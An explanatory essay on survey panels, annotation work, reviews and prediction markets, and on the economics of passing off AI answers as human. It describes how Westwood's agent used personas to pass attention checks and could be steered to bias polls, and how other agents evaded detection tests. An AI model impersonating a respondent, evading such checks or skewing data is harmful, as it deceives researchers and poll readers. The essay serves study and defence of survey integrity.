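# Paid human judgment and cheap AI impersonation: the economics of survey panels, annotation, product reviews and prediction markets

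## What do buyers of human judgment pay for, and what counts as impersonation?

Companies, researchers and shoppers often want people to answer questions such as what patients think of a treatment, which of two chatbot replies reads better, or whether a kettle leaks after a month. Four kinds of online market supply these answers: survey panels, annotation platforms, product reviews and prediction markets. AI systems can now produce many of the same answers very cheaply. *AI impersonation* is delivering an AI system's answer as a person's own, usually for money. How much harm it does in each market depends on who pays, what they pay for, and who checks the answers.

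### Four markets and how they pay

Most commercial surveys run on *opt-in panels*, pools of people who signed up to take surveys for pay. A client hires a research firm, which invites panel members who seem to fit and pays those who finish the questionnaire. Pay for an ordinary questionnaire is often a dollar or two, or less. Rarer respondents are paid more: one 2020 job for psoriasis patients offered $6 for an estimated five minutes. Some firms instead run *probability-based panels*, recruiting by random selection, for example from a list of postal addresses. These panels cost more, and people can't join them by volunteering. *Data Quality*, a textbook chapter by Moss, Litman and Robinson, puts the number of online surveys at about 5 billion a year, most of them run through market research panels. Clients throw out questionnaires that someone finished too fast or sent repeatedly from one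 internet address, and they open with *screener questions* meant to admit only the people they are after.

Annotation platforms sell labels and ratings. An AI developer might need to know whether a photograph shows a cyclist, whether a post is abusive, or which of two replies a person prefers, and uses thousands of such judgments to train or test a model. The developer pays the platform or a contractor, which pays workers by the item or by the hour, from a few cents for a simple label to professional rates for a doctor or a programmer. Amazon opened the best-known early platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2005 for jobs that computers could not do efficiently. Buyers check the work by including items whose answers they already know, or by giving the same item to several workers and comparing their answers. These checks work well for identifying cyclists but much less well for preferences, where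 an unusual answer may be honest.

Shoppers read product reviews for free, and shopping sites usually pay reviewers nothing. But good reviews raise sales, so some sellers pay for reviews of their own products, typically by refunding the purchase and sometimes adding a few dollars. If anyone checks these reviews, it is the site, whose staff can see that an account bought the product but not whether anyone used it.

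On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 62 cents implies a chance of roughly 62%. A trader who buys at that price gains 38 cents if the event happens and loses 62 cents if it does not. Winnings come from the traders on the other side, less any fees. Operators may verify traders' identities for legal reasons, but nobody needs to inspect a trader to judge accuracy, because the outcome shows who was right.

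Buyers of surveys and labels, and readers of reviews, value an answer because of who gave it, but they cannot tell from the answer who that was. A sentence about the side effects of a psoriasis drug is worth money to the drug's maker if a patient taking the drug wrote it, but it is worthless, or even harmful if the maker acts on it, when a healthy stranger wrote it.

Prediction markets fit this description less well, because a correct forecast is just as useful from a program as from a person. People who read the price rely on it to reflect the views of many traders, each with some information and their own money at risk. The form of impersonation that matters in these markets is one operator running a thousand accounts, which could look like a crowd while reflecting a single opinion.

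### Three ways AI gets into an answer

Talk of "AI in survey data" covers several quite different events. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three of them.

The mildest case is an *AI-assisted answer*, in which a real participant has a chatbot write some or all of a reply, typically to a question that asks for a written response. The participant fits the target group and holds the account. Whether this amounts to impersonation is a matter of degree. Someone who has a chatbot fix the grammar is still giving their own opinion, which the buyer doesn't get if the participant pastes in the chatbot's opinion instead.

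A person can also hand a survey link to an *autonomous agent*, an AI system that completes a whole task on its own in a browser or through an interface. Rothschild and colleagues put the best-known demonstration, by the political scientist Sean Westwood, in this category. Westwood built an agent that answered survey questions much as a person would and got past the usual quality checks.

Another kind of impersonator is an AI agent that has its own account on a managed panel, accepts invitations and completes one survey after another with no person involved. Panel platforms keep a lasting profile of each participant, examine device data and look for odd patterns across many studies, so the agent would need a believable history and would have to stay consistent with it. Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the participant-recruitment company CloudResearch, compared the difference between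 passing the checks in a single questionnaire and operating inside a panel to that between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault, in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

The distinction matters because evidence for one case is weak evidence for another. For example, we can learn little about how many agents hold panel accounts from an agent that completes its own builder's survey. Rothschild's group and Westwood disagree sharply about how much AI is already in the data. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for the survey platform Prolific, which Rothschild used to advise. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the group's reply in May 2026. The classification is useful whoever is right about the numbers.

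It does leave a gap, though, because an operator who already controls fifty accounts, each with a history, could have an agent answer whatever surveys arrive. The operator would still manage the accounts, so this would take far less technical skill than building an agent to run an account alone. Westwood raised a similar possibility with the Association for Psychological Science, suggesting that people who sell accounts overseas could have sophisticated tools. Such operators exist, and they were at work well before chatbots.

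### Faking before AI

Moss and colleagues argue that bad answers are as old as surveys, and they give two examples from before online panels. In the 1970s, researchers kept finding a few respondents who claimed to take drugs that did not exist. In Add Health, a large US study of adolescents, 253 participants reported having an artificial limb, but when researchers visited them in person, only two did. Those teenagers had no money to gain by lying, but online panels gave respondents a financial reason to give false answers.

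In the summer of 2018, psychologists using Mechanical Turk began to see gibberish in text boxes, random multiple-choice answers, and clusters of participants whose locations mapped to a statue in Buffalo or a lake in Kansas. Press reports blamed bots, but staff at CloudResearch, which made a tool for collecting Mechanical Turk data, suspected that people were responsible. They compared participants who were hiding their location behind about sixty server farms with everyone else. Moss recalls in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research* that the server-farm group did worse on every measure of quality but passed every test for bots. It failed questions of local knowledge, such as what an American would call the eggplant in a photograph.

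Litman's team followed this up over several years. In one test with pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name ("brinjal" for eggplant). They also showed a familiar human bias, guessing a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. The team then offered the people behind the suspect accounts $25 for a video call. In the first interview, Moss found several men in a dim room full of computers. None spoke enough English to hold a conversation, so they typed. The next day Moss excluded that participant and invited another, and the same men appeared. Hundreds of interviews followed. More than one interviewee named the Grand Canyon when asked about a favourite thing to do in New York. Some people worked alone and others in organised groups. The team also found Americans renting out their accounts,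 and one household that shared a single account and saw nothing wrong with it.

Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* that fraudulent users outside the United States, not bots, account for most of the quality problems. They drew on four studies over five years, on Mechanical Turk, the survey marketplace Lucid and other platforms. The finding seems solid for those years but may not hold now. Video interviews can only turn up people, so the picture tests are the stronger evidence against bots. Litman's team did this work between 2018 and 2023, before agents that can operate a browser were widely available, and CloudResearch sells the screening that keeps fraudulent users out. Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that AI agents could soon become a serious threat.

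The interviews also revealed a habit of falsely answering yes. While a researcher watched their shared screen, interviewees said they had recently bought a home in McMullen, Alabama, a town of 32 people, and picked out cruise lines that do not exist. In a separate survey of about 2,500 people, 417 claimed a recent home purchase in McMullen. Moss and colleagues trace this habit to screener questions. For example, a soft-drink company asks whether respondents drink Coca-Cola, and those who honestly answer "no" are screened out and earn nothing.

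Suppose a screener takes one minute, the survey behind it takes five minutes and pays $1, and an honest person qualifies one time in five. That person spends ten minutes per dollar and earns $6 an hour. Someone who qualifies every time by saying yes to everything spends six minutes per dollar and earns $10 an hour. This difference encourages liars to stay and honest members to quit, and the client cannot tell them apart because it sees only completed questionnaires. Economists call this *adverse selection*, in which bad sellers enter a market and good ones leave because buyers cannot distinguish them before paying.

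*Moral hazard* is a different problem, in which a genuine participant cuts corners because the buyer cannot observe the effort. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich who co-wrote a rebuttal, objected that they had used raw data and had treated a failed *attention check* as proof of a bot. An attention check is a question with a known right answer that catches careless or automated respondents. He argued that real people had rushed because the survey was long, boring and poorly paid.

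Verifying identity keeps impostors off a survey panel but does nothing about eligible panelists who get bored and stop reading the questions. Better pay may keep those panelists reading, but it also makes the panel more attractive to impostors.

### When the survey firm does the faking

Unlike the research firms discussed so far, Op4G worked against its clients. Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", opened in New Hampshire in 2010 and promised to split each participant's pay with a charity they chose. In 2014 three of its senior people, Frank Hayden, Frank Nappo and Daniel Harriman, agreed to invent survey data to raise revenue. The details come from the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive who joined the scheme soon afterwards.

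The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary panel members. Ants worked in the United States, Serbia, India and Brazil and were paid per survey. Each had an ID number and a spreadsheet tab of unique links. Stoudt's email of 17 March 2020 described a survey for adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis on biologic medication. It gave the payout as $6 and listed the number of completed questionnaires as 10,000. Stoudt had tried the survey and thought it would take two or three minutes. At three minutes a survey, $6 comes to $120 an hour, though prosecutors call the ants' fees nominal.

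Sometimes the firm mixed invented answers with real ones, which the conspirators called "scrambling the eggs". They also coached the ants on screener questions and on how long to stay in a survey, and encouraged them to hide their locations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy* (2025). Clients were checking all of these things, but their safeguards assumed an honest firm with a few dishonest respondents, not a firm that coached its respondents.

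Starting around 2018, the conspirators moved the business to a new company, Slice. According to the government, fabricated data helped generate about 90% of the two firms' revenue in the later years, and the firms billed more than $10 million for tainted work between 2014 and the start of 2025. Adverse selection also operates between firms, because a company that can fabricate 10,000 psoriasis patients on demand will tend to beat an honest competitor that has to find them.

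Prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people in April 2025. *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, reports that Hayden and Harriman pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in February 2026 and Stoudt in early March. Nappo pleaded guilty that summer, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026), which put the alleged victims at 64 or more, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital. Stoudt accepted joint liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. The court had set sentencing dates in May and June for the three who pleaded first, but Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*, from August 2026, does not mention any sentencing.

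A whistleblower brought the scheme down, not a client's data check. Retraction Watch credits Kristen Tripphahn, who joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired the firm in 2020 for a federally funded study of mindfulness. He was about to publish when an FBI agent told him that some of the firm's data were real but that nobody could say how much of his dataset was. His team discarded it and collected everything again. The numbers changed slightly and the main findings held, so the invented answers had no obvious effect on the results, even when compared with clean data.

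## When does it pay to pass off AI answers as human?

Op4G could profit from invented answers because it owned the panel. An outsider with an AI agent has to get into a panel, stay there and get paid, and survey pay may not cover the cost.

### The break-even calculation

Take one account on a survey panel. Let *w* be the pay for a task, *q* the chance that the buyer accepts the answer and pays for it, and *c* the running cost, which is what the operator spends on the AI system per task. Each task then brings in *qw − c* on average. Let *K* be the *account cost*, the price of obtaining an account that can earn, including any identity check, and *n* the number of tasks the account completes before the platform closes it. The profit on the account is

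n(qw − c) − K

and the operator breaks even when *n* reaches K / (qw − c).

Suppose a survey pays $1.50, the agent costs $0.05 to run, buyers accept nine answers in ten, and the account costs $30. The first two figures are Westwood's estimates and the other two are illustrative. Each task brings in $1.35 on average and costs $0.05, which leaves $1.30. After 23 tasks the operator is still ten cents short of recovering the $30, so the account turns a profit at the 24th. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

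| Change from the example | Gain per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.30 | 24 |
| AI system costs nothing to run | $1.35 | 23 |
| AI system costs $0.60 a task | $0.75 | 40 |
| Buyers accept half the answers | $0.70 | 43 |
| Buyers accept one answer in ten | $0.10 | 300 |
| Survey pays $0.50 | $0.40 | 75 |
| Survey pays $6 | $5.35 | 6 |
| Account costs $0.26 | $1.30 | 1 |
| Account costs $100 | $1.30 | 77 |

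Once the running cost is down to a few cents, cutting it further matters little compared with the acceptance rate and the price of the account.

The acceptance rate and the life of the account are also linked. In the example, a rejected answer costs the operator only the payment for that answer. A platform might instead close the account the first time it catches the agent, and pay nothing for that task. If it caught one task in ten, the average account would last ten tasks and earn $13, which is $17 less than the $30 the account cost. To recover that $30, the operator would have to keep the chance of detection below 4.6% a task, or about one in 22.

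### What an answer costs

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, estimated that a commercial model could complete a typical survey that pays $1.50 for about $0.05. That is a margin of 96.7% before counting rejected answers, the account, and the work of building the agent, which for Westwood included software to transcribe videos, describe images and type replies one key at a time.

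Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that eight of nine publicly available agent set-ups cost less to run than a survey paid its human participants, who earned £0.75 (roughly $1). Each set-up completed the survey forty times in January and February 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working through an open-source browser extension, cost $0.04 a survey, and a commercial agent called Browser Use cost just under $0.05. Perplexity Comet and OpenAI's GPT Agent cost $0.50 each, because a $20 monthly plan covered forty tasks. GPT-4o cost $0.60, and an agent called Manus was the exception at $1.81. The other three used models that people can download and run on their own computers, so they cost only electricity.

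Local models aren't quite free to run either, because they use electricity. The slowest of the three typically took ten and a half minutes. If the computer draws one kilowatt and power costs 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about three cents, hardly less than the cheapest commercial model. The team's figures also exclude the computer and the set-up time. At $1.30 a survey, it would take about 3,100 surveys to recover the price of a $4,000 computer. People probably have more reason to use a local model for independence than for price, since no company can refuse the job or cut them off. GensparkAI, a commercial agent the team also tried, would not complete the survey however they reworded the instructions. Another, Skyvern, could not get past the survey's anti-bot service, and the team still had to pay for its failed attempts.

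An agent that reliably passes good checks can cost far more to run than a survey pays. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) had an expert with full knowledge of their detection tests build an agent. The tests never caught the finished agent, but it cost $6.23 a run on a survey that paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes where people took 8.2. The researchers judged it too slow and too costly to earn money.

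Cost is a stronger objection than slowness, because an operator can run many copies of an agent at once. At $6.23 a run and a 90% acceptance rate, a survey has to pay more than $6.92 for the operator to profit, which rules out ordinary consumer surveys. On a $20 questionnaire for specialists, the same agent would make an average of $11.77 a task and recover the price of a $30 account in three tasks. The expert was trying to avoid detection, not to save money, so $6.23 is unlikely to be the lowest possible cost.

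Detection tests can therefore work without catching everyone, because they lower the acceptance rate of cheap agents and push people who want more answers accepted towards expensive ones.

### What an account costs

Many websites ask a new user only for a code sent by text message, and vendors sell ways past this check in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices per code for the year to July 2025: $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo-ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, a 26-cent code comes to $1.24 per working account, which a single $1.30 survey would cover.

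Accounts that have passed an identity check cost more. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters tried to buy accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform. One seller offered an Indian account for $25. Another asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid the $70, then $30 more for an extra the seller insisted on, and never received the account. Two hours of accepted work at $35 an hour would have covered the original price, but if sellers cheat a buyer half the time, the buyer pays an average of $140 for each $70 account that arrives.

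Some workers rent accounts instead of buying them. One in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch that the Canadian owner of an account passed on 50% of its earnings. These workers did the tasks themselves, but someone using an AI agent could make the same deal. On the survey figures above, an operator who gave the owner half the pay would keep $0.625 a task and have no purchase price to recover. If the platform then closed the account, the owner would bear most of the loss.

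Panel members who already have accounts pay nothing to get in. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study by Zhang's group, attributes the use of agents to survey participants trying to earn a few dollars. This is an interpretation, since Zhang's tests can't show who was behind a suspicious answer, but the incentive is clear. If a survey takes ten minutes and a panelist values that time at $6 an hour, handing the survey to an agent that costs five cents leaves the panelist $0.95 better off.

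A genuine member also has more to lose. If the account would be worth another $200 to its owner in future surveys, and the platform closes any account it catches, using the agent stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about one in 210. For the stranger with a $30 account, the threshold is one in 22. Even a weak check should therefore deter genuine members, provided they know about it and the panel sends them enough work to make the account worth keeping.

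### Does survey fraud pay?

People who work for survey platforms have argued that passing off AI answers as human does not pay. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific argues that survey fraud pays only at scale, and that well-run platforms prevent that scale by allowing one account per person and limiting how many surveys each person sees. Participants who are caught lose their earnings and their account, and other platforms may blacklist them. CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* adds that fraudsters must pay for custom engineering and model use, and that it is hard to get accounts past a check that matches a selfie to a government ID. The company had reviewed 300 million surveys in the previous year and had not confirmed any advanced AI agents.

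Both companies sell access to vetted participants. CloudResearch was less reassuring about the future, calling the economic incentive "overwhelming" and large-scale deployment inevitable.

The newer cost figures weaken part of the argument, because model fees and engineering are no longer much of a barrier. Rilla's team needed only a browser extension and an access key to run Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rightly add that low running costs do not establish that fraud is profitable at scale, since the accounts still have to last long enough to recover the investment. Suppose an operator spends $10,000 on development. If each $30 account completes 100 tasks, it makes a profit of $100, and 100 accounts recover the investment. If each lasts only 24 tasks, it makes $1.20, and the operator needs more than 8,300 accounts.

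The remaining argument against passing off AI answers as human is the cost of accounts and bans, and it is strong on a strict platform. A panelist who receives five surveys a week would need about five weeks to earn back the price of a $30 account, while the platform monitors them. A man in Kenya who managed a team of annotation workers told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Replacing them at $25 to $70 each would cost between $1,000 and $2,800.

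But "fraud doesn't pay" is too strong as a claim about surveys in general. The men whom Moss met on video calls evidently found fraud worthwhile even with human labour. Suppose a helper earns $1.50 an hour and takes ten minutes per survey, so each survey costs $0.25 in labour. Replacing the helper with an agent that costs $0.05 per survey raises the gain per survey from $1.10 to $1.30, a modest improvement for an operation that was already profitable. The bigger advantages are that an agent writes fluent English, so buyers accept more of its answers, and that operators can run more agents than they have helpers.

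Some operators do not need a profit. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. At $30 each, 52 accounts cost $1,560. The total would be higher because the panel would also have to invite those accounts into the right poll, but someone trying to move a poll would treat it as an expense, and bans and forfeited earnings do little to discourage them.

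### How fakes drive out honest answers

Fakes can damage a market even when most answers are genuine. George Akerlof explained why in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops and the price falls further.

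Survey answers fit the model well. Suppose a genuine answer is worth $2.00 to a buyer, a fake is worth nothing, and people will not take part for less than $1.20. If the *contamination rate*, the share of answers that are not genuine human answers, is *f*, then the average answer is worth 2(1 − *f*) dollars. At a contamination rate of 20%, that is $1.60, so buyers can still pay enough for people to take part. At 40%, it is $1.20. Above 40%, buyers will not pay enough and the market fails, even though more than half the answers may still be genuine.

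A buyer who responds to bad data by paying less loses human respondents long before AI agents, because an operator whose $30 accounts each last 100 tasks breaks even at $0.39 a survey.

In practice people differ in the lowest pay they will accept, so the market can shrink in steps. Suppose 50 people will answer for $0.80 and another 50 want $1.20. With 60 fakes among them, the average answer is worth $1.25 and everybody stays. Ten more fakes lower that to $1.18, so the second group leaves. That leaves 50 people and 70 fakes, and the average drops to $0.83, which is still enough to keep the first group. With 80 fakes, the average falls to $0.77 after the second group leaves, so the first group leaves too.

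The 40% threshold depends on the assumptions. It falls to 20% if the panel firm keeps $0.40 of what the buyer pays for each answer, and to about 27% if instead each fake does $1.00 of harm by misleading the buyer. A free check that lets the buyer refuse payment for half the fakes, and never rejects a real person, raises the threshold to 57% of the answers submitted.

Contamination also varies from survey to survey, and narrow targeting makes it worse. Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that studies video-game players, put the baseline for fraudulent or inattentive panel responses at 39% and warned that the actual rate is often higher, because clients screen for particular people. If 39 of 100 panel members are bad and the client wants a group to which one honest person in ten belongs, about six honest members qualify. If all 39 bad members claim to belong, they make up roughly 86% of the completed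 questionnaires. This is an upper limit, because not all inattentive people would lie to qualify, but it shows why it is much harder to get a genuine sample of patients with a rare condition than of soft-drink customers.

By these figures, parts of the survey market should already have collapsed. One reason they haven't is that survey clients, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, often don't know how bad the average is. Clients who overrate the data keep the market going and get wrong answers. Op4G's clients kept paying for years. Quantic Foundry describes a "race to the bottom" in which the client wants the survey done quickly and cheaply, and the firms between client and respondent mostly have the same incentives.

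### Would higher pay help?

Paying respondents more is an obvious remedy. Schneier on Security's *More AIs Are Taking Polls and Surveys* (2025) lists it among its fixes, because anyone offering 50 cents for ten minutes of mental effort should expect AI agents and sleep-deprived gig workers. Higher pay should attract people who value their time. It also gives honest members more to lose from a ban, because their accounts are more valuable to them.

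But higher pay also rewards impostors. Doubling the survey fee in the first example from $1.50 to $3.00 raises the agent's gain per task from $1.30 to $2.65 and lowers the break-even point from 24 tasks to 12. An operator who expects 100 tasks from an account could spend as much as $265 to get one and still break even, up from $130. Contamination falls only if genuine answers increase by a larger percentage than fake ones, and the supply of agents can grow much faster than the supply of people with psoriasis. Higher pay is therefore safest where accounts are hard to obtain and platforms close the bad ones quickly, but it could easily make the data worse on an open panel.

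### Cost per valid human answer

The *cost per valid human answer* is a better figure for comparing panels than the price of a completed questionnaire. It is everything the buyer spends, including pay, fees and checking, divided by the number of answers that are human and good enough to use. If the buyer spends $1.50 per answer and 40% of answers are unusable, each valid answer costs $2.50.

Checking lowers the cost of each good answer only if the buyer can refuse to pay for fakes. Suppose a buyer receives 100 answers at $1.50 each, 30 of them fake, and a check costs $0.20 per answer and finds every fake. If the buyer has already paid for all 100, checking raises the cost of each of the 70 good answers from $2.14 to $2.43, although the buyer then knows which answers to discard. If the buyer pays only for answers that pass, each good answer costs $1.79 and the impostors earn nothing.

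*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people online to judge how the word "they" was used in a set of sentences. The workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $59.82 per 100 correct ones, which implies that they got about 69% right. Cost per correct answer is an imperfect measure for a buyer of human judgment, because it excludes honest people's mistakes and can include correct answers from chatbots.

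The gap between survey platforms was much larger. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) reported that each respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on direct panels, which recruit their own members, and $74.43 on marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. Phelim Bradley runs Prolific, which sells access to a direct panel and whose researchers did the analysis. The underlying study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also found direct panels the most economical after applying quality thresholds, despite their higher list prices. The ratio depends on how strict the threshold is. The reported cost per valid respondent is also too low if some fakes pass the quality checks, because the buyer then counts them as people.

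## How far have AI respondents got into paid survey panels?

An operator with cheap accounts could make money by having an AI agent take surveys, but that doesn't show how many people are doing it. The best-known evidence, Westwood's 2025 experiments, is about what an agent can get past when someone uses it to take a survey. To measure how much AI is in the answers that panels actually deliver, researchers have to recruit ordinary participants and look for signs of AI. Their figures range from 1% to more than 80%, mostly because they counted different things on different platforms.

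### What Westwood's agent could do

Westwood built the agent from a program that read each survey page and entered answers at a human pace, and a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, that chose the answers. Before each run, the program drew a persona at random, with an age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political party. A prompt of about 500 words instructed the model to answer as that person. The program also passed the model its earlier answers, so that a persona who began the survey as a renter was still a renter at the end. Westwood repeated each core experiment 300 times.

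The agent took 20 attention checks from published research 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also handled the sort of question that catches human fraudsters, like the one about buying a home in McMullen. It never claimed to live in the fictitious town of Roscoville, Alabama, or to have visited the moon.

Some researchers now ask respondents to do things that a chatbot can do and hardly any person can, such as reciting the Constitution word for word or writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of these requests. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

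The agent's imitation of human respondents had flaws. It named the right state capital 74.8% of the time, which Westwood thought unrealistically high, although the rate was only 30% for personas without a high-school education. On a questionnaire about appetite for social chaos, it never agreed with either of two statements, whatever the persona, probably because of the model's safety training.

The direction of the agent's errors is a bigger worry for researchers than these slips. A person who clicks at random mostly adds noise, which makes a real effect harder to see, whereas Westwood's agent tended to give the answers that would confirm the researcher's hypothesis. In one test, Westwood repeated an experiment on whether people would support a US military strike on another country, which is a democracy in one version and not in the other. The hypothesis is that people are more willing to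 strike a non-democracy. Among human participants in 2019, 50% supported striking the non-democracy and 41% the democracy, a gap of 9 points. With the agent, the figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. If agents like this made up a tenth of a sample, the measured gap would rise from 9 points to about 11.5, and a researcher would have little reason to suspect anything.

The agent also correctly stated the experiment's purpose in more than 84% of runs, and Westwood concluded that it had inferred the hypothesis and conformed to it. That may be right, but the agent made its guess after answering. The original study is well known, so its result may well have been in the model's training data, in which case the agent could have reproduced it without working out what the researcher wanted. In another experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent inflated the effect by only 3 points.

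Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions was enough to bias its answers deliberately. When Westwood told it never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, the share of runs in which it named China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. An instruction to favour one party swung the agent's answers on presidential approval but barely changed its stated party affiliation. This is why Westwood worries less about a sample full of agents, which would look absurd, than about a few dozen planted in a close poll.

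### What the experiments leave open

Westwood generated most of these answers by sending the questions straight to the model, because entering answers into a survey page at human speed was slow. The paper documents the full process with a worked example, from reading the page to submitting the answers. Westwood published the code that produces the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore rerun the attention-check tests but not the part of the agent that operates a survey.

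Westwood also did not test the agent in a live panel, so the 99.8% is a pass rate for questions, not panels. Westwood writes, "I do not contend that synthetic respondents dominate online survey panels," but does suggest that AI fraud is already happening, partly because a data-quality firm estimates that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent. That estimate covers all fraud, including the human fraud that CloudResearch found.

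How well an agent impersonates a person also depends on the set-up. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a short survey about drones and privacy to the browser agents sold by Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, running each agent 90 times in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every time, after inferring from the consent form that the researchers wanted human answers. Anthropic's Claude finished 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent 28. Asking the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, Claude refused in all 30 runs. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agents answered truthfully that an AI system had been involved.

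The consumer versions of these tools are therefore bad at passing as human, at least with simple prompts, but an operator does not have to use them as sold. The nine set-ups that Rilla and colleagues tested at about the same time were told to identify as human. Only one, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, regularly disclosed AI use, doing so in 40% of runs.

### Searching the panels for agents

Andrew Gordon of Prolific led the broadest search for AI respondents so far, published as *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. His team recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms, including direct panels, marketplaces and mixtures of the two. The team mainly relied on an automated check of the environment in which each survey was running, and also used six behavioural signs.

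They flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like scripted bots than language models, because their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Three AI agents that the team ran through the same survey scored better than the human participants on nearly every measure.

That comparison is good evidence about the respondents the check flagged, but not about any agents it missed, since a capable agent would have looked like an excellent participant. The low figures therefore depend on how well the detector works. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the team tested the detector on 124 surveys completed by people and 125 completed by agents (25 each from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent Prolific had built), and it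 classified every one correctly.

The detector classified all 124 people correctly, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the handful of cases outside Mechanical Turk could all be false alarms. The bigger uncertainty is how many AI respondents it missed, because an agent built to evade this detector might behave quite unlike those five agents. Such evasion is possible, since a costly agent got past every test in the study by Zhang's group. Gordon's team also recruited only people with high approval ratings, as researchers usually do. This leaves out new accounts, which operators would have to start with unless they bought or rented existing ones.

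Prolific funded the study and made the detector. Gordon and one other author work for the company, and a third author used to advise it. The remaining authors, all academics, told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, citing Prolific's financial stake, and said that nobody could verify the results because the company had not given outside researchers access to the detector. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer at the University of California, Davis, who has studied the integrity of survey data and was not involved in the project, called the study "rigorous".

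The study's other main result also suits Prolific, which is a direct panel. Human participants varied far more in quality than the presence of agents could explain. Direct panels did better than mixed platforms, which did better than marketplaces, on nearly all of seven measures of behaviour, and the gap was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, used both results in an open letter in May 2026, which also advertised a guarantee that pays customers back double for any answer the company detects as an agent's.

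None of this makes the finding wrong, and researchers with no tie to the company have also found Prolific far cleaner than Mechanical Turk. But outsiders have to take the 1% figure largely on trust. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review of the field, notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the platforms' countermeasures work against people trying to beat them.

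Zhang and colleagues reported higher numbers. They first checked that their tests separated three AI agents from people whose identity they had verified, and then ran surveys on seven platforms. The share of participants who failed the tests ranged from 6% to 41% across the platforms. Among people they tested in person, 2.4% failed. If people online fail as often as people tested in person, and the tests catch every agent, then about 4% of respondents were agents on the platform with the lowest failure rate, and about 40% on the one with the highest.

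The first assumption is doubtful. Someone rushing through a survey at home for a dollar will probably fail more tests than someone sitting in front of a researcher. Sulik, who co-wrote Gordon's study, raised the same objection to counting respondents who fail attention checks as bots. The 4% to 40% range is better read as an upper limit for agents of the kind the tests can catch. Zhang's group concluded that some platforms currently seem to deliver data with few agents, which is close to Gordon's view.

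### People who ask a chatbot

A check for automated software should not flag a genuine panel member who pastes a question into ChatGPT, because that person is using an ordinary browser. Researchers have had to look for AI-assisted answers in other ways, and their estimates vary even more.

Xu and Malkin ran their drone survey on human participants in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available. The 250 participants, in five groups of about 50, all lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. The standard version took five minutes and paid $1.25. The page recorded copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin suspected chatbot use when a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using a chatbot at the end.

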